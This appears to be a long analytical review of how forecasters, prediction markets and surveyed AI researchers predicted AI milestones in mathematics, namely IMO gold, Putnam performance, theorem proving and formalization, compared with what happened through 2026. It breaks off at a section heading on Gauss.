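Since March 2021, Metaculus users have been forecasting when an open-source AI will win gold at the IMO. Question 6728, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), requires the AI to earn the equivalent of gold on the most recent IMO. The median forecast changed a lot before 2025 but hardly at all after that. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the November 2021 figure in the table, which evidently comes from the same question.

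| Date of reading | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 2039 | — |
| October 2024 | July 2026 | March 2025 to October 2028 |
| Around early 2025 | April 7, 2026 | February 2025 to March 2028 |
| July 2025 | June 21, 2026 | — |
| November 2025 | August 28, 2026 | July 2025 to March 2028 |

The last reading comes from the related questions listed beside *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics?* (qumeric, 2022). By then two companies had reached gold, but the median forecast date was two months later than it had been in July. The later date is understandable because forecasters could learn from a private model's score that gold was possible, but not when anyone would release a model that could do it.

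In November 2025, a quarter of the forecast's probability was still on dates before July 15, 2025, the first day of that year's exam, although nobody had resolved the question. Some forecasters may have thought an earlier result should count, and others had probably not updated their forecasts.

Metaculus does not appear to have resolved the question since. There is a good case that DeepSeekMath-V2 met the criteria. When DeepSeek released it in November 2025, that year's IMO was still the most recent, and the model's reported five full solutions were enough for gold. But DeepSeek did the grading itself, and a strict judge might not call a model open source just because its weights can be downloaded. If Metaculus accepts DeepSeekMath-V2, the October 2024 median forecast will have been about eight months too late and the 2021 median more than 13 years too late.

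DeepSeek V4 Flash is a weaker candidate, because Cline counted only its best attempt at each 2026 problem.

### The dispute over the 2025 announcements

People also argued about whether the July 2025 scores deserved to be called gold. OpenAI arranged its own grading, by three former IMO medalists who had to agree on each score. But it also published the proofs so other mathematicians could look for mistakes, which makes the score fairly credible.

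OpenAI's timing caused more anger. It announced its result after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. Mikhail Samin, one of the critics quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, wrote that companies cooperating with the IMO had agreed on July 16 to wait until at least July 28. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said the company had waited because the IMO Board wanted experts to verify the results and students to get their acclaim first, and that it had then received permission to announce on July 21.

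Noam Brown replied that OpenAI had spoken to an IMO board member, who asked it only to wait until after the award ceremony. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI had not taken part in the meeting with the other companies. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had not broken any agreement but had still failed to honor the competition properly.

Hassabis said Google DeepMind's system was the first AI to receive an official gold-level grading. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes less orderly grading that week, with representatives of AI companies walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. Coordinators normally use confidential marking schemes, hear from team leaders and discuss marks with each other to keep them consistent. No formal agreement set out how AI systems would take part.

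Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, had confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points. But in a statement quoted by the mathematician Emily Riehl in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, he said the IMO "cannot validate the methods". It could not confirm how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

Terence Tao, a Fields medalist on the AIMO Prize's advisory committee, explained why such details matter. He imagined a team leader who gives students several days per problem, rewrites the questions, allows internet searches, or offers hints. The leader might let six students work together and submit only their best solution, or quietly withdraw the team if it does badly. Under some of these conditions, students who would normally miss bronze might reliably reach gold.

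Selection alone can greatly improve a team's result. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of solving each of five problems, and so about a 3% chance of solving all five. If six such students work independently and the leader can always recognize a correct solution, the team has a 98% chance of solving each problem and a 92% chance of solving all five.

Tao declined to comment on any company's self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their test conditions after the contest, along with their scores.

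Mowshowitz accepted Tao's points but thought they mattered mainly for comparing one AI with another. He argued that nearly all high school students would still score zero with most of the help Tao described, so the models had clearly done something impressive. This is a good argument that the results were not trivial, but it does not help resolve a market that depends on whether a system followed a particular time limit or had only one attempt.

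Neither model had won the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, so the dispute did not decide Polymarket's contract. A trader could accept every proof and statement from both companies and still keep a bet on No.

### Writing a better question

Polymarket's main mistake was to depend on judges who might never rule. The Grand Challenge committee had been inactive for years, so its silence was not evidence of whether AI could win gold. Polymarket could have named someone in the rules to decide if neither source had made a statement by the deadline. It could also have specified that a gold-medal score did not count without a win in one of the two projects.

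A market's title needs to include the condition most likely to decide the result. "Will an AI win the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO grand prize in 2025?" is less exciting than the title Polymarket used, but nobody would mistake it for a question about what the best private model can do.

It also helps to ask separate questions about ability and access. Suppose traders give a 70% chance that any AI reaches the gold cutoff and a 30% chance that an open-weight model does so under the same rules. That leaves a 40% chance that only closed models succeed, which can't be worked out from the odds on a single question that combines the two conditions.

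It is often better to forecast points than medals. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* calls medals a "fickle metric", partly because people and AI systems find different problems hard. A single point can also decide a medal. In the British Mathematical Olympiad results for 2026, one British student won gold with four complete solutions and one extra point, while three teammates with 22 points each missed silver by one point. A question about the number of complete solutions, or about several different scores, would reveal more about an AI's ability.

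The rules should also limit attempts and hints. Naming the IMO as the judge is more practical than in 2025, because AI companies had a set time for submitting solutions in 2026, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. But the IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* reports that OpenAI is now a top-level sponsor of the IMO Association. A market that relies on the IMO's verdict should therefore require the company to publish the proofs.

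However, a market with more conditions is less likely to get an answer, because it may require an exact test that nobody runs. Pfau kept the rules for the public-model market short for this reason. That market allowed nine hours for all six problems, which gives the AI a small advantage because students get two separate sessions and cannot carry time over from one to the other.

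## What did surveyed AI researchers expect on the Putnam and on theorem proving?

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected an AI to match the best Putnam contestants in about 2050, and a similar group surveyed in 2019 expected it in about 2031. AI systems did it in late 2025. The researchers expected it to take longer for an AI to routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals, with median forecasts between 2042 and 2060. It is arguable whether any system does that yet.

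### The people and the questions

The four surveys went only to people who had recently published AI research at leading venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first, from 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a follow-up from 2019. The research group AI Impacts reran the 2016 survey, with almost all the questions unchanged, as the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported another round, conducted in October 2023 with a much larger group.

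| Survey | People invited | Replies | Answers on the Putnam | Answers on theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 of 1,634 | 45 | 31 |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 296 usable, from 2,652 invited | 45 | 40 |
| 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two conferences | About 700 | — | — |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 of 18,459 | About 250 | About 250 |

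The numbers in the last two columns are much smaller than the headline numbers because each person received only a few randomly chosen tasks. The Putnam date in the 2016 survey comes from only 45 of the 352 respondents. The respondents were experts in machine learning, and few probably knew much about mathematics competitions. They were also not known to be skilled forecasters, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 survey paper.

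The Putnam item had the same wording in 2016, 2019 and 2023. It requires an AI to "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition", described as a contest whose questions have known solutions but are difficult for the best young mathematicians. The item sets no time limit, and either formal or informal proofs would count.

The theorem item is much more demanding. The AI must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for today's leading mathematics journals, and it must also come up with those theorems itself. One brilliant proof would not be enough, nor would many proofs of statements that people supplied.

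The 2023 survey added an item in which an AI receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems (worth $1 million each), and has to "solve one without more input from humans".

Except in 2019, respondents estimated when a task would be feasible, not when somebody would do it. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. If a lab first does a task in November 2025, the task was therefore feasible by roughly November 2024, and perhaps long before that if no rich lab had tried. An achievement thus gives only the latest plausible date for feasibility. A forecast that put feasibility 24 years after the achievement was at least 25 years too late.

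Zhang and colleagues instead asked when a task would be "achieved and made public", because outsiders can check that more easily. That condition is harder to meet, so it should have produced later dates than the 2016 question if opinions had stayed the same.

### How the answers become one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers then fitted a gamma curve to the three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at 0% on the day of the survey and climbs toward 100%. Its height after t years is

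F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and the constant Γ(k) makes it level off at 100%. A computer finds the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

The researchers then averaged the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. The group's median date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%. Suppose three people put their 50% dates 5, 10 and 100 years away, and each has the simplest gamma curve, with k = 1. After 13 years their probabilities are about 84%, 59% and 9%, which average just over 50%, so the group's date is about 13 years away. The plain average of the three dates is about 38 years, so this method gives one extreme answer much less influence.

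Many answers were extreme. In 2016, one respondent gave the Putnam milestone an even chance of being reached within 5 years, and another thought that would take 1,000 years.

Zhang and colleagues preferred to take the median k and the median θ across all respondents and draw a single curve from those two numbers, citing evidence that this makes forecasts more accurate. When they applied this method to the 2016 answers, the Putnam date moved from 2050 to 2060 and the theorem date moved from 2060 to 2056. The exact years deserve little weight, because the same answers can put the Putnam ten years before publishable theorems or four years after them, depending on the method. Both methods also assume that every respondent thinks the milestone will happen eventually, since a gamma curve always approaches 100%.

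### Why fixed years gave later dates

Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the years. The other half received three years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probabilities. A perfectly consistent person's answers would fit the same probability curve in either format.

Respondents asked for probabilities gave later dates than those asked for years. In 2016, the median answer for the Putnam was a 50% chance within 35 years among those asked for years, and within 50 years among those asked for probabilities. In 2023, the corresponding figures for an AI that could outperform people at every task were 17 and 34 years. The survey team did not know which version was more accurate, so it gave both equal weight.

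Nobody has established the cause, and Zhang and colleagues leave it for future research. A plausible explanation is that people take the years in the question as a hint. Someone who sees "10, 20 and 50 years" may assume that the interesting changes happen over half a century and spread the probability accordingly, while someone who has to name a year starts from their own guess.

The 2019 answers on the Putnam fit this explanation. That survey asked about milestones at much nearer dates, 1, 5 and 10 years ahead. The median respondent given those dates put a 50% chance at 10 years, slightly earlier than the 12.5 years from the group asked to supply years, so the usual delay did not appear. One group had only 23 people and the other 22, so this is suggestive at best.

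The split also explains why different figures circulate for the same survey. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the 2016 forecasts as 2051 for the Putnam and 2066 for theorems. Those dates match the raw median answers of 35 and 50 years from the respondents who supplied years, and leave out the other half.

### The forecasts

Where the table gives two dates, the first comes from averaging the curves and the second from the median k and θ.

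| Survey | Match the best Putnam entrants | Routinely prove publishable theorems | Solve a long-standing open problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2050 or 2060 | 2060 or 2056 | Not in the survey |
| 2019 | 2032 or 2031 | 2042 or 2044 | Not in the survey |
| 2022 | On a chart only | On a chart only | Not in the survey |
| 2023 | 2033 at the latest | 2045 | 2050 |

The 2023 survey paper gives medians of 22 years for proving theorems and 27 years for solving an open problem. It plots the Putnam median on a chart without printing the number, but the Putnam is not on its list of tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, so the median was no later than October 2033.

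The same chart shows the 2022 medians for mathematics. Grace and colleagues also compared the 2022 and 2023 answers, using respondents who gave years. The typical answer on theorems hardly changed. The typical Putnam answer became about three years earlier, but the margin of error was so wide that this could easily be chance. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released between the two surveys. Over the same period, the median date for AI outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, only two years after the date for routinely proving publishable theorems.

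The biggest change came between 2016 and 2019, when the predicted Putnam date moved 18 or 29 years earlier, depending on the method. Some of this may be because the 2019 question listed nearer years. But the respondents who supplied their own years did not see that list, and their median also fell, from 35 years to 12.5. The two surveys mostly reached different people, so it is hard to tell how many researchers changed their minds.

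Zhang and colleagues also surveyed the 2016 respondents again, and two of them answered the Putnam question both times. In 2016, one of the two said AI had an even chance of succeeding within 200 years. In 2019, the same person said five years, which turned out to be about one year too early.

### What happened on the Putnam

DeepSeekMath-V2, the open-weight model released in November 2025, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, according to DeepSeek. The best student scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so solutions may have been in the model's training data.

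The December 2025 exam was a better test because the problems were new. AxiomProver's solutions to all twelve would be worth 120 points, against 110 for the best student, but the eight it finished within the exam time would be worth 80. ByteDance reported that Seed-Prover 1.5, a newer version of its Lean prover, solved eleven problems in nine hours. That would match the best student's score, but students get six hours. Numina-Lean-Agent, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to write Lean proofs, later solved all twelve. All three systems produced formal proofs, so there is little doubt that the solutions were correct.

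The Putnam item can be considered met, because its wording sets no time limit and several systems equaled or beat the best student without one. One could object that AxiomProver's 80 points fell short under a six-hour limit. But the question in the 2016 and 2023 surveys was only whether a leading lab could do it within a year, and in December 2025 it would be hard to argue that no lab could speed up such a system enough in that time.

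The 2016 forecast was 24 years later than November 2025, or 34 years later by the other method. The 2019 forecast was five or six years too late, and the 2023 forecast was at most eight years too late. The 2019 error needs no adjustment because the question was about public achievement. The 2016 and 2023 respondents were estimating when the achievement would become feasible, so their errors are at least a year larger than these figures.

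The researchers look less wrong when judged by their probabilities than by the medians. In 2016, those who supplied probabilities gave the Putnam milestone an average 17% chance of being feasible within ten years. Under logarithmic scoring, that is a loss of about 2.6 bits, the same as for Yudkowsky's 16% forecast for olympiad gold. The median respondent in that group gave only 5%, a loss of 4.3 bits. In the 2019 survey, the averaged curves reached 25% at the start of 2026, so the respondents thought a result as early as November 2025 was unlikely but plausible.

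The 2016 respondents were not this pessimistic about AI progress in general. Their answers implied that about four of the survey's milestones would happen by the start of 2022, but Zhang and colleagues counted only two that had: winning at poker and beating professional testers at Atari games. Levermore (2023) assessed all 32 of the survey's narrow tasks in March 2023, counted more generously, and judged that about as many had happened as the researchers expected. At that point, there was little reason to think the mathematics forecasts were decades too late.

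### Theorems and open problems

It is arguable whether AI has met the theorem item's conditions. AI systems now clearly prove theorems that journals will publish, and peer-reviewed journals have published Axiom's proofs. OpenAI's mass release of mathematics papers in October 2026 is evidence that AI does this "routinely", despite the three retractions. It is harder to show that an AI thought of the theorems itself. People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, so the solutions are no evidence that AI can choose what is worth proving.

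One can still reasonably argue that the item has been met, since it requires only that a leading lab could build such a system within a year. That claim is hard to test unless a lab tries.

The open-problem item is easier to defend as met. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026. Levent Alpöge guided part of the work, so a strict reader could say that the AI had "more input from humans". But only someone very pessimistic about the labs would think that no lab could manage without such help within a year.

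The table shows how many years too late each median forecast was, or would be if the two arguable items count as met. It uses November 2025 for the Putnam and late 2026 for the other two, without the extra year for feasibility.

| Survey | Putnam | Theorems, if met | Open problem, if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 24 or 34 | 33 or 29 | — |
| 2019 | 6 or 5 | 15 or 17 | — |
| 2023 | At most 8 | 19 | 24 |

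The 2023 respondents also seem to have put the two research items in the wrong order. They expected an AI to prove publishable theorems routinely about five years before it solved a famous open problem, presumably because famous problems are harder. But the open-problem item requires only one success, and people have already chosen the problem. An AI that can put a very large effort into one well-defined question may therefore solve a famous problem before it can do the everyday work of a research mathematician.

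## How did superforecasters and forecasting crowds do on mathematics?

Superforecasters and forecasting crowds mostly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2022, superforecasters, who are people with a strong measured record on earlier questions, gave the gold-medal result of July 2025 a 2.3% chance. In 2021, a crowd of paid forecasters expected the best AI score on a set of competition problems to be 12.7% by mid-2022, but it was 50.3%. A survey of forecasts for 2025 was much more accurate, and its median for one very hard mathematics test was within a percentage point of the result.

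### The Hypermind forecasts

MATH is a collection of contest problems that require an answer, not a proof. In August 2021 the best AI system solved 6.9% of them. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had released the dataset, commissioned forecasts on it and three other benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. The forecasters predicted the best score as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

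Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) compares the first round of forecasts with the results. The crowd forecast a score of 12.7% for June 2022, an increase of about six points in a year. The actual increase was over 43 points, because of Google's Minerva model. The crowd had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that it expected one that soon.

Minerva's result came out on the day the forecasts resolved. Had they resolved a day earlier, when the record was still about 7%, the crowd's forecast would have been slightly too high. The size of the 2022 miss is therefore partly due to chance timing. That timing doesn't explain the error in the 2025 forecast, since AI reached the predicted score three years early.

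Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. Hypermind's interface limited how widely they could spread their probabilities, which may have made some forecasts look too confident. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who missed by even more than the crowd, commented that 50.3% would very likely have been above Lifland's 90% range even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety used a tool without those limits and gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3% in 2026, four years later. Steinhardt concluded that the progress really was surprising.

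Steinhardt thought most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. At least one person had told his group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. As he admitted, this is weak evidence because no researchers had registered forecasts to compare.

One commenter, who acknowledged having the benefit of hindsight, argued that the forecasters should have allowed for a jump in scores because so few methods had been tried on MATH. The best score on Lambada, an older language benchmark, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Another reader was surprised that the Metaculus forecast for olympiad gold had hardly moved after Minerva.

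Progress also beat the crowd's forecasts on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and on a test of understanding video. It fell short of the forecast on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

### The second year

Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022. The best MATH score by June 30, 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had expected slightly more progress. The Metaculus crowd's forecast was similar. Hypermind's forecasters also did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result was far outside their range.

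Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) ranks Metaculus and Steinhardt roughly level at the top, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from a separate 2022 tournament, with Hypermind last. The tournament had no forecasts for 2023, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts for 2024 with those Metaculus users made a year later. This was a reasonable stopgap, but it didn't test the tournament's forecasts against actual results.

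*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence that the researchers improved is thin. Steinhardt based his first-year impression of them on hallway conversations, but in the second year he had formal forecasts on two benchmarks, made for small rewards. He suspected that the effort of making a formal forecast explained part of the difference, and that experts who choose to register forecasts may be better at forecasting.

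A forecast of 80% on the MATH benchmark could look too high or too low depending on whether the model was allowed to use tools. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a reader pointed out that a version of GPT-4 with code execution had reached 84.3%. Another replied that the question assumed no calculator, because a short program can solve many contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers.

### The 2022 tournament

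The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It was mainly about threats to humanity, but it also had questions about nearer events, including AI progress in mathematics. According to Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the rounds of forecasting. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The organizers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the merged groups debated again before everyone submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the whole process.

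*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that after four months of debate, neither side had materially changed the other's views on existential risk, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. But the superforecasters raised their forecasts on MATH between the first stage and the last. At first they gave a 5% chance of a score above 55%, and many had evidently not taken account of Minerva. Steinhardt thought some might have run out of time to do so.

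The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. The table adds the logarithmic penalty for each probability, in bits.

| Result | Superforecasters | Penalty | Domain experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
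| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |

The experts' forecasts were closer on all four results, but they also thought each one unlikely. Their 8.6% for gold was close to the 8% that Paul Christiano had published that February. The superforecasters' penalty for gold was about twice Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2.6 bits. In early 2022, traders in a small play-money market on Manifold had already put gold by 2025 at 40% or more, which was a much better forecast.

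The experts' figures may come from very few people. On two other AI questions in the tournament, Hadshar counts 27 to 34 superforecasters but only five to nine AI experts. If the olympiad question drew similar numbers, one unusually confident expert could have moved the 8.6% noticeably. The four results are also weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be, because better language models helped with all of them.

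According to Hadshar's summary of their arguments, the teams disagreed about how fast AI in general would progress. Those who expected fast progress pointed to the latest language models and to milestones reached sooner than expected. The doubters replied that people had been making overoptimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. Some also thought that the methods of the day would need a fundamental breakthrough, not just more computing power.

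### Did July 2025 meet the olympiad question?

The institute says the question asked for the year in which AI would "win a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad". In its summary, the institute gives no further conditions and counts the July 2025 results as a success.

Only students can win medals, so a more sensible strict reading of the question is that an AI had to enter that year's contest and get a gold-medal score from the IMO's own markers. Davies (2025) reported that, of the two companies, only Google had entered and that the IMO had confirmed its result. Google DeepMind's 35 points therefore meet this reading, while OpenAI's privately graded 35 do not.

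The July 2025 results would not meet an even stricter version that required the IMO to verify how the model worked as well as its solutions, or one that required the system to be open source, as the Metaculus question on olympiad gold did. The institute's description includes neither condition, so it seems fair to count the forecast as resolved.

### The tournament's other questions

Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions that the institute could score by mid-2025, although the superforecasters looked much worse on the AI questions. The tournament had 172 questions in all and also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. On the 38 scored questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance.

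Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and here the experts were further off:

- Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.
- Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

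Experts may expect faster progress in their own field, whatever it is. That would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Choosing forecasters only by how well they forecast the olympiad might therefore select optimists about technology, who would do badly on questions about hydrogen.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

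These rules would not have helped with the olympiad question. Assuming "no change" meant forecasting no gold, and in 2022 there was no series of AI olympiad scores to extrapolate. The participants were still far more accurate than members of the educated public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

The institute found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk, so the superforecasters' poor result on olympiad gold is little reason to prefer the experts' higher estimates of the danger from AI.

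### The Metaculus tournament

Metaculus has a longer record on AI, though little of it is about mathematics. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers.

Prieto tested for bias by looking at where each true value fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. If a crowd is unbiased and well calibrated, about half of the true values should be above its median and about a tenth in its top 10%. Prieto found no evidence of bias over all 69 questions, but that result combined underestimates of progress on benchmarks with overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

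The crowd was not very accurate either. Metaculus used a logarithmic score on which higher is better and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range gets zero. Despite offering prize money, the tournament had an average score of 0.70, against 2.17 for all comparable questions on the site. About 30% of the forecasts did no better than the even spread. Forecasts were no more accurate on questions that had more forecasters.

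Prieto warned that most of these questions resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after. The benchmark finding still fits the results from Steinhardt's first year and the 2022 tournament. Prieto examined the biggest misses and did not think any of them came from a paper published just before the deadline, as Minerva's was.

### The survey of forecasts for 2025

Later forecasters predicted results on a mathematics benchmark much more accurately. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and another group. The table shows the five research benchmarks.

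| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The 40% median for FrontierMath may combine two quite different forecasts, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to 24%. To be right, a respondent who knew about o3 had to predict an increase of 17 points, while one who did not had to predict almost 39. The survey's organizers updated the reference scores several weeks after its release, and some respondents clearly based their SWE-bench forecasts on the old score.

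FrontierMath also has answers that a program can check, so a good forecast of its score is little help in predicting when AI would write acceptable proofs. The forecasters were also looking only about a year ahead, compared with almost three years for the tournament's participants in 2022.

AI Digest found most of the respondents through its newsletter and X, and 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, so they were not a typical crowd. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They tended to give higher FrontierMath forecasts than the other half, but they were no more accurate over the survey as a whole.

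This group was unusually optimistic, but some of its forecasts were still too low. It underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points, and its median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, compared with an actual figure of $30.4 billion.

Forecasting research mathematics even a year ahead can also be difficult. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January predictions, including one that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI proofs, the author decided within months that this forecast had failed, then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous.

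## How fast was formalization expected to go, and how fast did it go?

Until 2025, people based their expectations about formalization on the pace of human teams, which had needed years for each major theorem. Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, begun in 2024, allowed five years for only part of the proof. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude formalized the whole proof in 11 days. Mathematicians still disagree about how useful such formalizations are, because a correct formal proof can be very hard for others to build on.

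### The human pace

Mathematicians proved the four colour theorem in 1976, but Rothgang's *Growing mathlib* dates its formal proof to 2005. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Their proof relied on computer code that referees could not fully check. According to Solovyev's *The Flyspeck Project*, Hales began formalizing the proof at the beginning of 2003 to remove any doubt. His team finished in August 2014, more than eleven years later.

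Later projects were quicker. In December 2020 Peter Scholze proposed the Liquid Tensor Experiment to check whether a difficult recent proof was correct. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) reports that Johan Commelin and more than a dozen contributors finished it in July 2022, after 19 months. In 2023 Terence Tao led a team that formalized the main result of a new 33-page paper in three weeks, according to Buzzard, who is quoted in MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. That is about 11 pages a week for a whole team, on a paper well suited to formalization. Tao (2023) called it short and elementary enough to plan most of the work in advance, in a "blueprint" that splits the proof into small steps for volunteers.

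Freek Wiedijk, a Dutch computer scientist, keeps a list of 100 theorems as challenges for formalizers. After about 20 years, the last one without a formal proof was Fermat's Last Theorem. By then few specialists doubted that people could formalize hard mathematics, and the obstacle was the labor it took. After a six-year project, Paulson (2023) concluded in *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician* that existing tools could handle even the most advanced results.

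Formal proofs take so much labor partly because they are much longer than the prose they come from. Researchers call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor, after the creator of an early proof language. Urban's *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* describes an AI project that produced 160,000 formal lines for a large part of a 241-page topology text. That is at least 660 lines a page, or about 17 formal lines per printed line if a page holds 40 lines.

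Some of the extra length comes from steps that a human reader fills in without noticing. In *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, Patrick Shafto, who runs a US defense research program on AI and mathematics, describes a theorem whose formal version needed 39 definitions and lemmas. The whole paper it came from had 19.

Missing background can add greatly to the work of formalizing a proof. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) compares two formalizations of an AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which is about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The first needed about 33,000 lines because it assumed two results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, while the second assumed nothing and needed 1.2 million. A proof's page count is therefore a poor guide to how much work it will take to formalize, because the first team to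 formalize a theorem in some area may have to formalize much of the area too.

### What people expected

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In November 2023, someone who was evidently Buzzard called formalizing a proof of the theorem "a gigantic project" in an online exchange with Tao.

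Buzzard's grant of about £934,000 covered five years, and the project aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. It would assume some large theorems from that decade and formalize the rest of the argument. SPP 2026's *Formalizations in LEAN*, a blog post from the time, called even this extremely ambitious. Work began in 2024, so the partial proof was due in about 2029, with the complete proof left for later.

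AI did not immediately change those expectations. In September 2025, after an AI system had formalized a major theorem about primes, Jason Rute wrote in Poiroux's *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (2025) that he didn't think the approach "would currently scale to FLT". Fermat's Last Theorem (FLT) depends on many elaborate definitions, and the AI had used only about 30 basic ones. Rute may well have been right about that system at the time, but a different system finished formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem eleven months later.

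Forecasts for ordinary research papers were vaguer. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), the mathematician Mitchell Taylor recalls that he and his colleague Jaume de Dios Pont had guessed that formalizing research in Lean "might one day be possible" because AI would get good at coding first. In February 2026, Shafto still said that formalizing the literature would take a prohibitive amount of human effort. That month, de Dios Pont suggested that language models could now formalize research. Within a month, he and Taylor, who had taken about ten hours of Lean classes, had formalized two of their joint papers.

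Many papers take longer than a month to write, so for those two, formalizing was probably already as quick as writing. Taylor admits the code was extremely poor. By November 2026 it was much better, and more than a dozen mathematicians in his field had formalized their own papers. Buzzard, introducing Taylor's account, suspected he would not have believed it in 2024.

### Gauss and the strong prime number theorem

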